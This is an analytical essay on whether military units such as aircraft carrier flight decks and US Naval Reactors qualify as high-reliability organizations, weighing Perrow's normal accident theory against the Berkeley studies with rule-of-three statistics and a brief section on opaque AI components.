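# Whether military organizations can be high-reliability organizations

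## Two theories of accidents and the organizations they describe

A high-reliability organization runs hazardous, complex technology at high tempo for long periods with very few serious failures. Accident researchers disagree about whether armed forces can be such organizations. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people run them. A group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, answered that a few organizations run such technologies for years with hardly a serious failure, and tried to find out how they do it.

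Both sides take much of their evidence from the US armed forces. The Berkeley group studied the flight decks of aircraft carriers, and the political scientist Scott Sagan, who sided with Perrow, studied near-misses in the command of US nuclear weapons. Perrow began with a reactor accident, whereas Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the Berkeley project began with organizations that were prone to fail but had not. The US military is so large, and operates so many kinds of technology, including reactors, jets, munitions, missiles and warning radars, that it offers examples for both approaches and for almost any other theory of accidents.

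### Perrow's theory

In 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's later encyclopedia article on his theory, traces the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they were trained to, which made things worse. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived two hours into the accident had not looked at it afresh.

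Perrow generalized from this case. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so they add backups, buffers and alarms. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way no designer foresaw, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators. Two properties of the system determine how likely this is and how far the damage spreads.

Interactive complexity is the degree to which a system's parts can affect one another in ways operators neither expect nor see. It rises when parts sit close together, when several subsystems depend on one component, when the system has feedback loops, and when operators have to infer its state from indirect readings. An assembly line has little interactive complexity because a breakdown in the middle does not interact with a breakdown near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has much more.

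Tight coupling is a lack of slack between steps, which lets a failure spread before anyone can intervene. In a tightly coupled system, the steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, and the only substitutes are those the designers provided. A university is loosely coupled because someone else can take the class if a teacher is absent.

Perrow arranged systems on a chart with these two properties as its axes. Some of his examples:

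| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | dams, rail transport | nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, nuclear weapons accidents, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | universities, government agencies with many goals, "military adventures" |

Perrow locates the danger in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. When an accident arises from the structure of such a system, through interactions nobody foresaw, he calls it a normal accident or a system accident. It is normal in the sense that the possibility comes with the design and trying harder will not remove it, even if such accidents are rare. Two military entries on Perrow's chart are in this category. The aircraft carrier is not on the chart, and much of the later debate is about where it belongs.

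Perrow defines system accidents narrowly. He excludes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each of them. He later excluded the 2011 Fukushima reactor accident too, in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*. A military disaster therefore supports the theory only if someone shows that small failures interacted unexpectedly among people who were trying to be safe. Decades without disaster do not count heavily against the theory, since Perrow expects system accidents to be rare. This makes the theory hard to test by counting accidents, which is one reason its defenders look so closely at near-misses.

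Perrow concluded that society should abandon the systems with the greatest catastrophic potential, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that he is pessimistic because he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or install interlocks. The objection seems right, though Perrow concedes much of it. He gives the example of air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. On this reading, accidents are inevitable as long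 as the design stays complex and tightly coupled.

The theory also describes a dilemma about authority in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organization sees the state of the whole system. But operators also need local discretion, because only those close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected interaction between small failures. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organization to be centralized and decentralized at once. He found that managers of risky systems usually erred towards centralization, and he saw no clear way out short of massive and inefficient redesign.

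### What the Berkeley group meant by high reliability

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began their project in the mid-1980s, and the organizational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them. They worked with three organizations: the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the electricity company Pacific Gas & Electric, which ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) open *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* with the claim that accidents in such systems are "normal". They grant that this claim appears well grounded in experience and theory, then point to a small group of organizations that seem to be exceptions.

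Researchers have never quite settled what qualifies an organization as an exception. In 1990 Roberts proposed counting the times an organization could have failed catastrophically and did not. If the count is in the tens of thousands, it is a high-reliability organization. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous business passes this test, since one can imagine a catastrophe at every second of its working day. They argue that the proper measure is an accident rate for a given activity over a common period.

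Rochlin's 1993 definition, which Roberts reproduces, uses different criteria. The organization must stay safe to be allowed to continue, and must also meet high demands for performance. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more capacity. It is reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error, because it may not get another trial after the first error. It manages complex technology in real time, and outsiders notice and criticize any decline almost at once. These criteria concern the pressures on an organization much more than its results, so an organization could meet all of them and still have a disaster. The condition about outsiders also fits some military work better than other work. Everyone aboard a ship will know of a crash on its flight deck, but people outside a classified warning centre may never learn of a false alarm there.

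In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld drew five principles from the case studies, and these have become the standard account of how high-reliability organizations work. Dietterich (2018) summarizes them in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*.

1. Preoccupation with failure: people study every known failure and near-miss, encourage the reporting of mistakes, and take a long quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
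2. Reluctance to simplify: the organization keeps people of different backgrounds and uses adversarial reviews, so that any odd event gets more than one interpretation.
3. Sensitivity to operations: a small group always has a detailed picture of what is going on, and keeps checking whether known causes account for it.
4. Commitment to resilience: teams practise surprise and improvisation, on the assumption that some failures will get through.
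5. Deference to expertise: decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank.

The 1999 paper called the fifth principle "underspecification of structures"; Weick and Sutcliffe later gave it its familiar name. The principle is also the group's answer to Perrow's dilemma. According to Roberts, decisions follow the hierarchy in routine operations and pass to the people with expertise in emergencies and at high tempo, so an organization can be centralized and decentralized at different times. Dulac and colleagues are not persuaded, pointing out that although the most junior sailor on a carrier can stop a landing, that decision goes in only one direction and the conditions for it are simple. When many local decisions interact, people may together cause an accident even though each acts sensibly on what they can see.

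This difference rests on a disagreement about what people can change. Perrow treats complexity and coupling mainly as facts about the technology. According to The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary on a website about psychological safety, the 1999 paper holds that attentive people come to understand more of the complexity and can loosen the coupling by interrupting and redirecting the technology. Dulac and colleagues question whether the Berkeley cases are relevant. In their view, neither air traffic control nor carrier operations are tightly coupled, because controllers keep aircraft far apart and carriers can delay or divert flights. La Porte himself had also written of "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". If Dulac and colleagues are right, Perrow's theory would predict that carriers are safe.

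However, Rochlin and colleagues also report that nobody, on or off the ship, can know the content and sequence of every task that flight operations require. A crew can understand each technique almost completely and still not grasp the whole operation, which is where Perrow looks for the causes of accidents.

### Reliability, safety and combat effectiveness

Part of the confusion comes from the word "reliability". In engineering it is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents and unacceptable losses, and is a property of the whole system. Dulac and colleagues show that each can exist without the other. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its landing legs and software worked as specified. The legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, and the software treated these as touchdown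 and shut off the engines. The operators at Three Mile Island also followed their training reliably during the accident. Conversely, an operator who prevents an accident by breaking a bad rule has acted safely but not reliably.

Armed forces have a further aim, combat effectiveness, the ability to defeat an enemy. An air-defence battery that fires whenever its crew gives the order is reliable, but it is not safe if one of those orders sends a missile at a friendly aircraft. A battery that never fires will never hit a friendly aircraft, but it cannot defend against an enemy. Dulac and colleagues note that the Navy could lower the accident rate on carriers by slowing the landings, flying only in perfect weather and using only its most experienced pilots, but it would then train badly for war. The Berkeley researchers usually use "reliability" to mean safety and performance together, at a level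 of risk that the organization accepts. Their claim is therefore stronger than a claim about safety alone, and it needs evidence of both.

### Which organization is on trial

"The military" is too large to be reliable or unreliable as a whole. The claim could be about a flight deck, a ship, a service such as the Navy, or an entire armed force, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others. Roberts acknowledges that her group studied subunits. A carrier's crew also has to navigate, handle weapons, manage supplies, and house and feed some six thousand people, and the carrier is itself part of a task force, a navy and a defence department. She concedes that by studying the parts, the group may have solved the wrong problem precisely.

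The two schools can both be right about the units they studied, but neither has shown much about a whole armed force. The carrier USS Enterprise once ran aground, which a record of its landings would not show, however good. Nuclear command spreads across many organizations with their own interests, so a study of it tests something much larger than a deck crew. The Berkeley group's approach has a further problem. Roberts acknowledges that most research in its tradition starts with organizations the researchers believe to be reliable and then looks for what they have in common. Without a comparison group of organizations that failed, one cannot tell which of the common features made them reliable.

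### What a clean record proves

Claims of high reliability often rest on the absence of accidents. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a drug trial shows no case of some side effect, and they use the rule of three: if n independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p, which gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 trials, this bound is very close to 3/n.

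Suppose a crew has loaded live bombs 300 times without an accident. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its accident rate at 3/300, or 1%. The crew may be far safer than that, but its record alone cannot rule out a 1% rate, and at that rate a service that loads bombs 50,000 times a year would have 500 accidents a year. After 30,000 loadings without an accident, the upper bound would fall to one in 10,000.

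Rare dangers are much harder to judge. If the only sensible trial is a year of operation, 40 years without a disaster leave a ceiling of 7.5% a year, which is compatible with a disaster every thirteen years or so. Tens of thousands of opportunities, as in Roberts's test, can accumulate on a flight deck. They do not accumulate for nuclear crises. (Carrier landings do sometimes end in accidents, so for them the better measure is the accident rate itself.)

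The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that the risk stays the same, and that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked. A clean record can also include a lot of luck, since counting only catastrophes as failures makes near misses look like successes. Perrow reports that after Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions for a catastrophe were absent each time.

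### Why opaque AI reopens the question

An opaque AI system is one whose users and makers cannot trace why it gave a particular output. It is usually a neural network, built by a training process that adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs fit the examples, rather than by people writing rules one by one. Its makers can measure how often it is right, but they cannot tell from the weights why it gave a particular answer.

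An opaque component makes a system harder to understand and information about it less direct, and both are on Perrow's list of what makes a system complex. It also makes an organization less like the ones the Berkeley group studied, which, by La Porte's account, knew almost everything technical about what they were doing. Dietterich, a computer scientist, argues that people and AI together must function as a high-reliability organization wherever errors could be catastrophic. He says this requires the human members of the team to be able to understand the AI system's structure and predict its behaviour. He would not deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability.

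Testing can make up for some of the missing understanding, within the limits of the rule of three. Ten thousand trials without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only under similar conditions, and an enemy has good reason to change the conditions. Copies of one network also share its flaws, so an unanticipated input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest, including any that the designers installed as a check on the others. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards that were meant to be independent.

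## The case for reliability: the Berkeley studies of aircraft carriers

The Berkeley group found its best evidence on aircraft carriers, where most safeguards are people checking one another. Rochlin and colleagues followed USS Carl Vinson and USS Enterprise, under four captains in all, through their training off California and across the Pacific into the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a third carrier, USS Theodore Roosevelt.

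The researchers mostly watched and listened. Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value, because researchers have to know the basics of an organization before they can ask useful questions, and no literature covered those basics. The group published its 1987 article in the *Naval War College Review* for an audience of naval officers, whom it thanked as hosts, and called the findings preliminary. The article contains few counts apart from some figures on landings, so much of the case rests on the judgement of outsiders who were plainly impressed.

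### Young crews and incomplete manuals

A flight deck crew does the work of an airport on one short runway that rolls with the sea. Jets take off and land at close intervals, and the crew refuels them with their engines running, among live bombs, on a deck wet with salt water and oil. A senior officer told the researchers that half of the twenty-year-olds doing this had never seen an aeroplane close up.

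Air traffic control and electricity supply, the group's other two cases, depend on careful selection, long training and stable teams. A carrier has much less of all three. Half of its officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months. Roughly every eighteen months, the ship has to rebuild its working organization from scratch in a workup, the training period before a deployment.

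The Navy's manuals do not account for this success. Rochlin and colleagues describe the written flying procedures as a book of historical errors, which forbids actions that have gone wrong before but gives little guidance on what works best. Other written rules describe how the separate tasks fit together, but not how to make the whole system run smoothly. No two carriers are quite alike, so crews have to work out even how to park aircraft by trial and error. One of the researchers tried it on the model deck that the ship's handlers use for planning, and jammed the aircraft so thoroughly that a real crew would have had to push one over the side.

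### How the crew keeps what it knows

Rochlin and colleagues identify three ways knowledge survives the turnover. The most important is the pool of chief petty officers, senior enlisted specialists who often have long service in one trade and move among similar ships. Many officers and some of the crew have also served on other carriers, though in other jobs. And because replacements arrive continually, even mid-deployment, some people on board always know the ship already.

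All this depends on constant training. Everyone except the most junior both teaches and learns. A typical lieutenant commander is mastering his present job, training his juniors and learning about his next post. If he has just arrived, he also has a few weeks to learn what is specific to this ship.

The paper also credits the turnover itself with some of the Navy's success. It treats stable, routine work as a threat to reliability, because people who never face anything new stop paying attention. On a carrier, young officers arrive with new ideas, old chiefs defend the traditional way, and their arguments keep even standard procedures under scrutiny. Officers also have to earn the respect of chiefs who know the work better than they do. People who move between ships take lessons with them, often as "sea stories", and procedures that newcomers must learn quickly tend to become robust.

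Turnover alone cannot make a carrier reliable. The evidence fits better with the more modest view that chiefs and constant training let the Navy tolerate turnover, and that the Navy gains some vigilance as a side effect. The article reports that officers with a special talent for a task may never do it at sea again, and that individual improvements often disappear before the ship can consolidate them. It also cites studies of other military units in which constant turnover destroyed cohesion and kept soldiers frustrated.

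Evidence from ships that lack continuity supports this reading. The first crew of a new Nimitz-class carrier could not arrange aircraft on the deck effectively. The shipyard had installed the model deck at right angles to the real one, where it also blocked the handling officer's view from his only window. Even after an ordinary refit, an established carrier spends many weeks practising with single aircraft, and many more building up to dense traffic.

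### Who decides on the flight deck

On paper a carrier has a steep hierarchy, and its officers have powers of enforcement that no civilian manager has. The researchers expected formal orders and salutes, and often found them, but not in flight operations. Officers plan the next day's flying by arguing, in person and by telephone, over the competing needs of the mission, training, maintenance and weapons. Each officer resists demands that would endanger his own unit while pressing the others for support. A superior settles the matter by direct order only when they deadlock, which is rare.

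Once flying begins, events move too fast for appeals up the chain of command. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck has the authority, and in the proper circumstances the duty, to suspend operations immediately. Superiors may review or criticize his judgement afterwards, but they do not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right. This protection matters as much as the authority, because a sailor who expected punishment for a false alarm would hesitate.

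Rank still matters in the informal system. Rochlin and colleagues call it the system's lubricant because everyone's standing is settled and predictable, so officers have less reason than many civilian managers to hoard information or undermine one another.

Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini's *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) distinguishes three patterns of authority in the same organization. In routine work people follow rank and written procedure. When the tempo rises, authority passes to those with the skills for the task, and people of different ranks deal with one another more as colleagues. In an emergency the crew follows a division of duties that it has already worked out and rehearsed.

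This switching resolves Perrow's dilemma about authority less well for the accidents that worried him most. Crews can rehearse a deck fire because they know what a fire is. When small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw, the crew may not recognize that there is an emergency, or know which rehearsed pattern applies.

The freedom to interrupt was also limited to the flight deck. The navigation bridge works under more formal and traditional rules, and Roberts thought something like the deck hand's authority would help there too. Enterprise, one of the two ships the group followed, ran aground during the study period.

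### Heedful interrelating

Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, used carrier flight decks to explain how hundreds of people keep their actions consistent when no one is directing all of them, which flexible authority does not explain. In what they called heedful interrelating, people contribute their own actions, keep in mind the whole system those actions belong to, and subordinate what they do to what the joint work requires. A sailor who sets the landing equipment, for example, would have in mind the pilot and the controllers who depend on the setting, and would fit its timing to theirs.

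"Heed", a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, means acting carefully, attentively and with some self-criticism. A crew can follow a procedure with or without heed. Weick and Roberts predict that errors become rarer as people relate their actions to one another's more heedfully. They also distinguish a group's maturity from its heed, so a new team may be more attentive than one that has worked together for years. If they are right, this helps explain how a carrier can cope with the turnover of half its officers each year.

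Weick later added that the people he and Roberts had seen avoid accidents never got into anything without making sure they had a way out. He also described groups in which each member knows every role well enough to take over any that falls vacant.

The theory's weakness is that heed is hard to observe separately from its results. If observers call a crew heedful because it has few accidents, the prediction that heedful crews have fewer accidents is true by definition. To test it, someone would have to rate crews for heed before knowing their accident records. McKinley, Wood and Moon (2011) consider heedful interrelating critical to high-reliability organizations, which they define as organizations that produce outputs dependably and with little variation. That definition makes the theory easier to test, but it applies to good factories as well as flight decks.

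### Three kinds of redundancy

Redundancy means having another way to carry out a task when the first one fails. Rochlin and colleagues distinguish technical, supply and decision redundancy on a carrier.

Technical redundancy is duplicate equipment, such as computers and radar antennas. Supply redundancy is the stock of aircraft and spare parts that the ship carries to replace what breaks or what an enemy destroys. This stock makes the deck fuller and moving aircraft more dangerous, but the Navy accepts the added risk for the sake of fighting power. Perrow's complaint that backups bring hazards of their own is therefore partly valid even on a well-run ship.

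The researchers were most interested in decision redundancy, in which people check one another's decisions and can take over one another's jobs. During landings, almost everyone involved is on one of several voice channels, and they constantly pass the same information back and forth. This sounds like chatter to outsiders, but experienced sailors hardly listen to the content yet react almost instantly to any departure from the usual pattern.

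A ship has no room for spare departments, so people with other jobs serve as backups. Some teams normally work below capacity and can absorb the work of a team that fails. Many officers and senior enlisted sailors know several jobs besides their own. In the Combat Direction Center, where fairly junior officers direct the ship in combat, several people are "just watching" even in calm periods. No other room could replace the centre, but each of its tasks has a backup somewhere. If the centre can no longer control the ship's fighters, a radar aircraft or another ship in the group can do it.

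### The arresting gear, in numbers

A jet landing on a carrier lowers a hook, which catches one of several steel cables stretched across the deck. Machines below deck, called arresting-gear engines, resist the pull of the cables and stop the aircraft. For each landing, the crew must set each of four engines for the speed and weight of the approaching aircraft. If the weight setting is too heavy, the cable can tear out the hook, and if it is too light, the jet can roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

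Separate teams in separate compartments set the arresting engines by hand. Up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening, and the control tower and the landing signal officer, who guides pilots in from the edge of the deck, repeat the settings. In April 1987, while the researchers were aboard, Enterprise took its 250,000th arrested landing. By then the engines had been set about a million times, and the ship had no record of a setting error that caused the loss of an aircraft.

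By the rule of three, this record would put the rate of such errors below about three per million, with 95% confidence, if the million settings were independent. They are not fully independent, because the four teams act on the same call from the tower. If the tower misidentifies the aircraft and nobody notices, all four engines will be set wrong, which is a common-mode failure. Rochlin and colleagues recognize this danger and point to further independent checks in the tower. In addition, a hook normally catches only one cable, so a landing tests only one of the four settings.

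It is therefore safer to count landings. With n = 250,000, the upper bound is 3/250,000, or about one in 83,000 landings. Aircraft had made 70,000 landings on Carl Vinson, a newer ship, without any reportable incident that anyone could recall, which gives a bound of about one in 23,000.

The paper's own estimate is based on the views of experienced chiefs and the officers in charge of deck equipment, who thought that the whole US fleet had made perhaps six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. The paper's estimate of about one error per million settings implies some 6.5 million settings over that period, or 1.6 million landings, about 80,000 a year. That total is plausible for a fleet with a dozen or so carriers, since the paper also reports 8,000 to 10,000 landings in a typical deployment.

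| Basis | Settings | Landings |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound from Enterprise's record (95%) | 3 per million | 12 per million |
| Estimate from fleet veterans' memories | 1 per million | 4 per million |

The two sources are consistent, since the estimate is below the bound. But the clean record is weak evidence about Enterprise in particular. At the estimated fleet rate, an average ship would be expected to make one serious error in a million settings, and would have about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of making none.

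Rochlin and colleagues compare their rate of one in a million with the chance of a mid-air collision on a domestic airline flight. The comparison somewhat favors the carrier, because its rate is per setting and the airline rate is per flight. The carrier's rate is four times higher per landing, and it covers only one of the many things that can go wrong. It is still remarkably low for a task that crews perform 600 to 1,000 times on a busy day. The count of errors is less certain because it depends on what veterans remembered. Even if they remembered every case, six or seven events are few enough that chance alone leaves the true rate uncertain by a factor of about two.

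A larger gap is that the evidence doesn't show why the rate is low, because the Navy did not record errors that someone corrected in time. Suppose that teams get one setting in a thousand wrong and the listeners miss one error in a thousand. One setting in a million would then be wrong and uncorrected. The rate would be the same if teams got one setting in 100,000 wrong and the listeners missed one error in ten. Cross-checking reduces errors a thousandfold in the first case but only tenfold in the second. The researchers credit the low rate to redundancy and to the crew's familiarity with one another's jobs. They are probably right in part, but only a log of corrected errors could show how much these factors contribute.

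The task is also unusually easy to learn from, because crews repeat it constantly, the correct setting is known, and a bad mistake becomes obvious within seconds. Success here is good evidence about other frequent tasks with clear outcomes, such as fuelling or loading, but much weaker evidence about a judgement that a crew makes once in a career.

### The authors' own warnings

Rochlin and colleagues do not present reliability as something a carrier simply has. They followed one ship whose workup the Navy had shortened by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish its training during a demanding exercise at sea. The crew succeeded, with some help from referees who adjusted how they evaluated it, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher and the crew was openly unhappy with its performance. In a note, they suggest that a similar strain, from combining two exercises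 that were usually separate, may have contributed to the grounding of Enterprise.

That warning is as important as the arresting-gear figures. Two weeks is a small part of a workup, yet observers could see the difference. The Berkeley researchers concluded that carriers need a minimum of time at sea and of experienced people, especially chiefs, to keep performing at that level.

They also worried that nobody would speak up in time. A naval officer's training and the stories he admires teach him to be ready for anything, and the Navy is visibly reluctant to say that it is not ready until matters are "far into the red zone". A deck hand can halt a landing without penalty, but a captain may find it much harder to report that his ship should not sail, and the two decisions have very different consequences for their superiors.

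The Berkeley researchers accept that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in wartime, when the Navy must take some risks to get ships where it needs them. Their fieldwork took place in peacetime, so it cannot show how far the balance shifts. The carrier losses of 2024 to 2026 have made that question more pressing.

### Whether the researchers chose only successes

The Berkeley group began with organizations it believed to be reliable and had no failures to compare them with. The carrier study makes this problem worse, because the reliable organizations did not share the same features. Air traffic controllers work in stable teams and carrier crews turn over constantly, but the researchers explained how each arrangement helps. If both stability and turnover can explain reliability, the researchers need to show what evidence would count against their theory.

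The researchers also could not easily tell useful habits from ones that had outlived their purpose. Roberts notes that they studied current practice without knowing its history, and illustrates the risk with an admittedly apocryphal story. An inspecting officer asks why one member of a gun crew always stands to the side with his fist held out. Nobody knows until a veteran of the First World War explains that the man in that position used to hold the horses. A researcher trying to explain the crew's accuracy might have mistaken this habit for one of the causes.

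One decent reply is that a success is the right thing to study if the question is whether success is possible. Rochlin and colleagues were answering a literature that expected most such organizations to fail spectacularly at some point, and a well-documented exception is evidence against a sweeping version of that view. It is weaker evidence against Perrow's own view, because he expected system accidents to be rare.

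The other reply is that the study contains comparisons, though it was not designed around them. The ship with the shortened workup did worse than one would expect of a fully trained ship, and the new carrier's crew struggled where experienced crews did not. In both cases the researchers saw reliability fall when training or continuity was missing, as their explanation predicts. These are only a few observations by people who already held the theory, but they are better evidence than a list of things that successful ships have in common.

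The Berkeley researchers also made a prediction about the Soviet Navy, which was fitting out a large carrier and had a more rigid structure than the US Navy and much less training on the job. They expected it to need several workups of two or three years each, and probably to lose lives, before it approached Western levels of activity. This would have been a useful comparison between navies with similar ships and different organizations, but the Soviet Union never completed its first nuclear-powered carrier, and the conventional carriers it was then fitting out allowed only a much looser test.

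### Whether a flight deck can stand for the Navy

The other objection is that the group studied subunits. Tom Mercer commanded the ship that Weick and Roberts studied. According to *High Reliability in Practice*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode, his responsibilities ranged from munitions and aircraft to baking bread and producing television. A good record on the flight deck does not show that the rest of the ship is reliable, let alone the Navy as a whole.

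In the group's defence, the flight deck depends on the rest of the Navy. Its air wing trains ashore in separate squadrons and rejoins the ship before each deployment, its backups include other ships, and its chiefs come from a pool that serves the whole fleet. A crew that turns over every forty months could not stay reliable if the wider Navy did not keep supplying people who know the work. The carrier studies therefore contain some evidence about the Navy, which is favourable in this respect.

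The same dependence also leaves the deck crew subject to decisions made elsewhere. The crew did not choose to cut two weeks from the workup, and a deck hand's authority to stop a landing does not extend to budgets. Roberts points to Paul Schulman and Emery Roe for a remedy. They argue that reliability is increasingly a property of networks of organizations, and that researchers should study it during disruption and recovery as well as normal operations, and over generations. For a carrier, that would mean studying the officials who decide its training time as well as the sailors who operate its arresting gear.

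## The case for reliability: US Naval Reactors and cautious technology

The Berkeley researchers boarded nuclear-powered carriers but did their work on and around the flight deck. In his blog post *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe*, Soule points out that the classic studies of high reliability left out carrier propulsion plants and nuclear maintenance, where he gained his own experience.

Reactor crews work in nearly the opposite way from deck crews, who master a job that no manual fully describes. In the reactor plant, headquarters engineers set the standards, sailors follow written procedures word for word, and designers are slow to change the machine. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, is responsible for this work and belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Hyman Rickover, then a captain, started it in 1948 and ran it until 1982.

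### What the programme claims

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reports 97 operating reactors, more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation and more than 177 million miles steamed on nuclear power as of December 2024. It claims that "there has never been a reactor accident", nor any release of radioactivity that harmed people's health or the environment. The totals have since grown. A Navy news story, DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, gives 7,700 reactor-years across 273 reactors, and the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) gives 179 million miles.

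The claim covers only reactors, not whole ships. The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, and USS Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99. In 2012 a shipyard worker set a fire that damaged the submarine USS Miami so badly that the Navy scrapped her. None of these counts as a reactor accident. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, report that surveys of the Thresher and Scorpion wrecks, most recently in 1998, found traces of radioactive cobalt from the cooling systems in the sediment but no sign of a leak from the fuel.

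If each reactor-year counts as a trial, the rule of three puts the accident rate below 3/7,600, or about one in 2,500 reactor-years, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, a fleet of 97 reactors would have an accident about every 26 years. The calculation also assumes independent trials, although reactors of one class share a design and would share its flaws.

Civilian reactors offer a rough comparison. American power reactors have run for something like 5,000 reactor-years, with one large core melt at Three Mile Island and a smaller one at the Fermi plant. At one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, the Navy would have had about a 22% chance of completing 7,600 reactor-years without an accident. At two per 5,000, the chance falls to about 5%. The Navy's record therefore suggests that its reactors are safer than civilian ones, but it doesn't prove this and gives little indication of how much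 safer they are.

### One office from design to disposal

Federal law makes Naval Reactors responsible for the Navy's reactors from research and design through operation to disposal, and for choosing and training the people who run them. Its headquarters staff make all major technical decisions and post their own representatives at the laboratories and shipyards. If Naval Reactors approves a weak component, it cannot pass the problem to another agency, because it will still be responsible for the component decades later.

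Naval Reactors also learns how its predictions turned out. Since 1957 the Navy has sent all the spent fuel from its reactors to Idaho for examination. Engineers there compare how each core behaved at sea with what its designers expected, according to *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (Houston, 2026), the director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

The director serves an eight-year term, according to Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors*. That is long enough to live with the consequences of many decisions, whereas most senior officers change posts every two or three years. But Admiral John Richardson, who became director in 2012, left in 2015 to lead the Navy.

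Houston still interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself, a practice that Rickover began. Recruits who are accepted spend 24 weeks in a classroom and another 24 on a training reactor, and must qualify again on each new ship. Officers must later pass headquarters' engineering examination, and anyone about to command a nuclear ship takes another course there. Rickover wanted operators to understand why a procedure works, since a sailor who knows only the steps cannot tell when they no longer fit the situation.

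The programme also watches closely for small errors. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) describes rules under which radiation technicians must stop anyone whose work could lead to a "deficiency", a term that covers anything someone could have done better. This resembles the deck hand's authority to halt a landing, but it applies to slow, planned work, where stopping is less disruptive.

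### Why Rickover preferred proven designs

Rickover explained his principles to a House subcommittee in May 1979, two months after Three Mile Island. He did not want ships to depend on highly experimental equipment. He wanted wide margins between normal operation and the point of damage, proven materials, and systems simple enough for operators to control directly instead of relying mainly on automatic controls. He also wanted a full-scale version of a new plant to run on land before a crew took one to sea. Part of the reason was that a submarine's crew has to keep the plant running, and repair much of it, without engineers aboard or outside help.

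Rickover had learned some of this caution from a failure. The programme developed two kinds of reactor in the early 1950s, one cooled by pressurized water and the other by liquid sodium. USS Seawolf went to sea in 1957 with the sodium design and operated successfully until her first refuelling, but Rickover judged sodium plants expensive to build, complex to run, slow to repair, and liable to long shutdowns after minor faults. Every American nuclear warship since has used pressurized water.

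Rickover distrusted designs that were simple only on paper. In a 1953 memorandum, he made fun of reactors that had never been built, which he described as always simple, small and cheap, while real ones are late, expensive and complicated. A new design can look simple just because nobody has tried to build it, and he preferred designs whose problems engineers had already encountered.

The Navy still has the same preference. Houston reports that it recently refuelled two older attack submarines with cores that had been in storage for several decades, although nobody had refuelled that class for nearly 15 years.

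### SUBSAFE

Thresher was lost on a deep test dive. The Navy's court of inquiry thought that a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed and that seawater had sprayed the electrical equipment, shutting down the reactor. The crew then could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to rise, probably because ice had blocked the compressed-air lines. If the court was right, the reactor's protective system worked, but it left the submarine without main power when the crew needed it to surface.

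The shipyard had some warning. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a House committee in 2003 that inspectors had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints before it sailed and found 14% below standard. If the sample was typical, about 400 joints were below standard.

In December 1963 the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a certification programme meant only to keep seawater out of a submarine's hull and to let the submarine recover if some gets in. Builders must supply "objective quality evidence", meaning a measurement or test result that someone else can verify, for every part the programme covers. A weld without such a record does not pass, even if it is sound. The programme manager builds the submarine, a separate technical authority sets the requirements, and a separate safety office audits compliance, so a manager who is late or over budget cannot waive a requirement alone.

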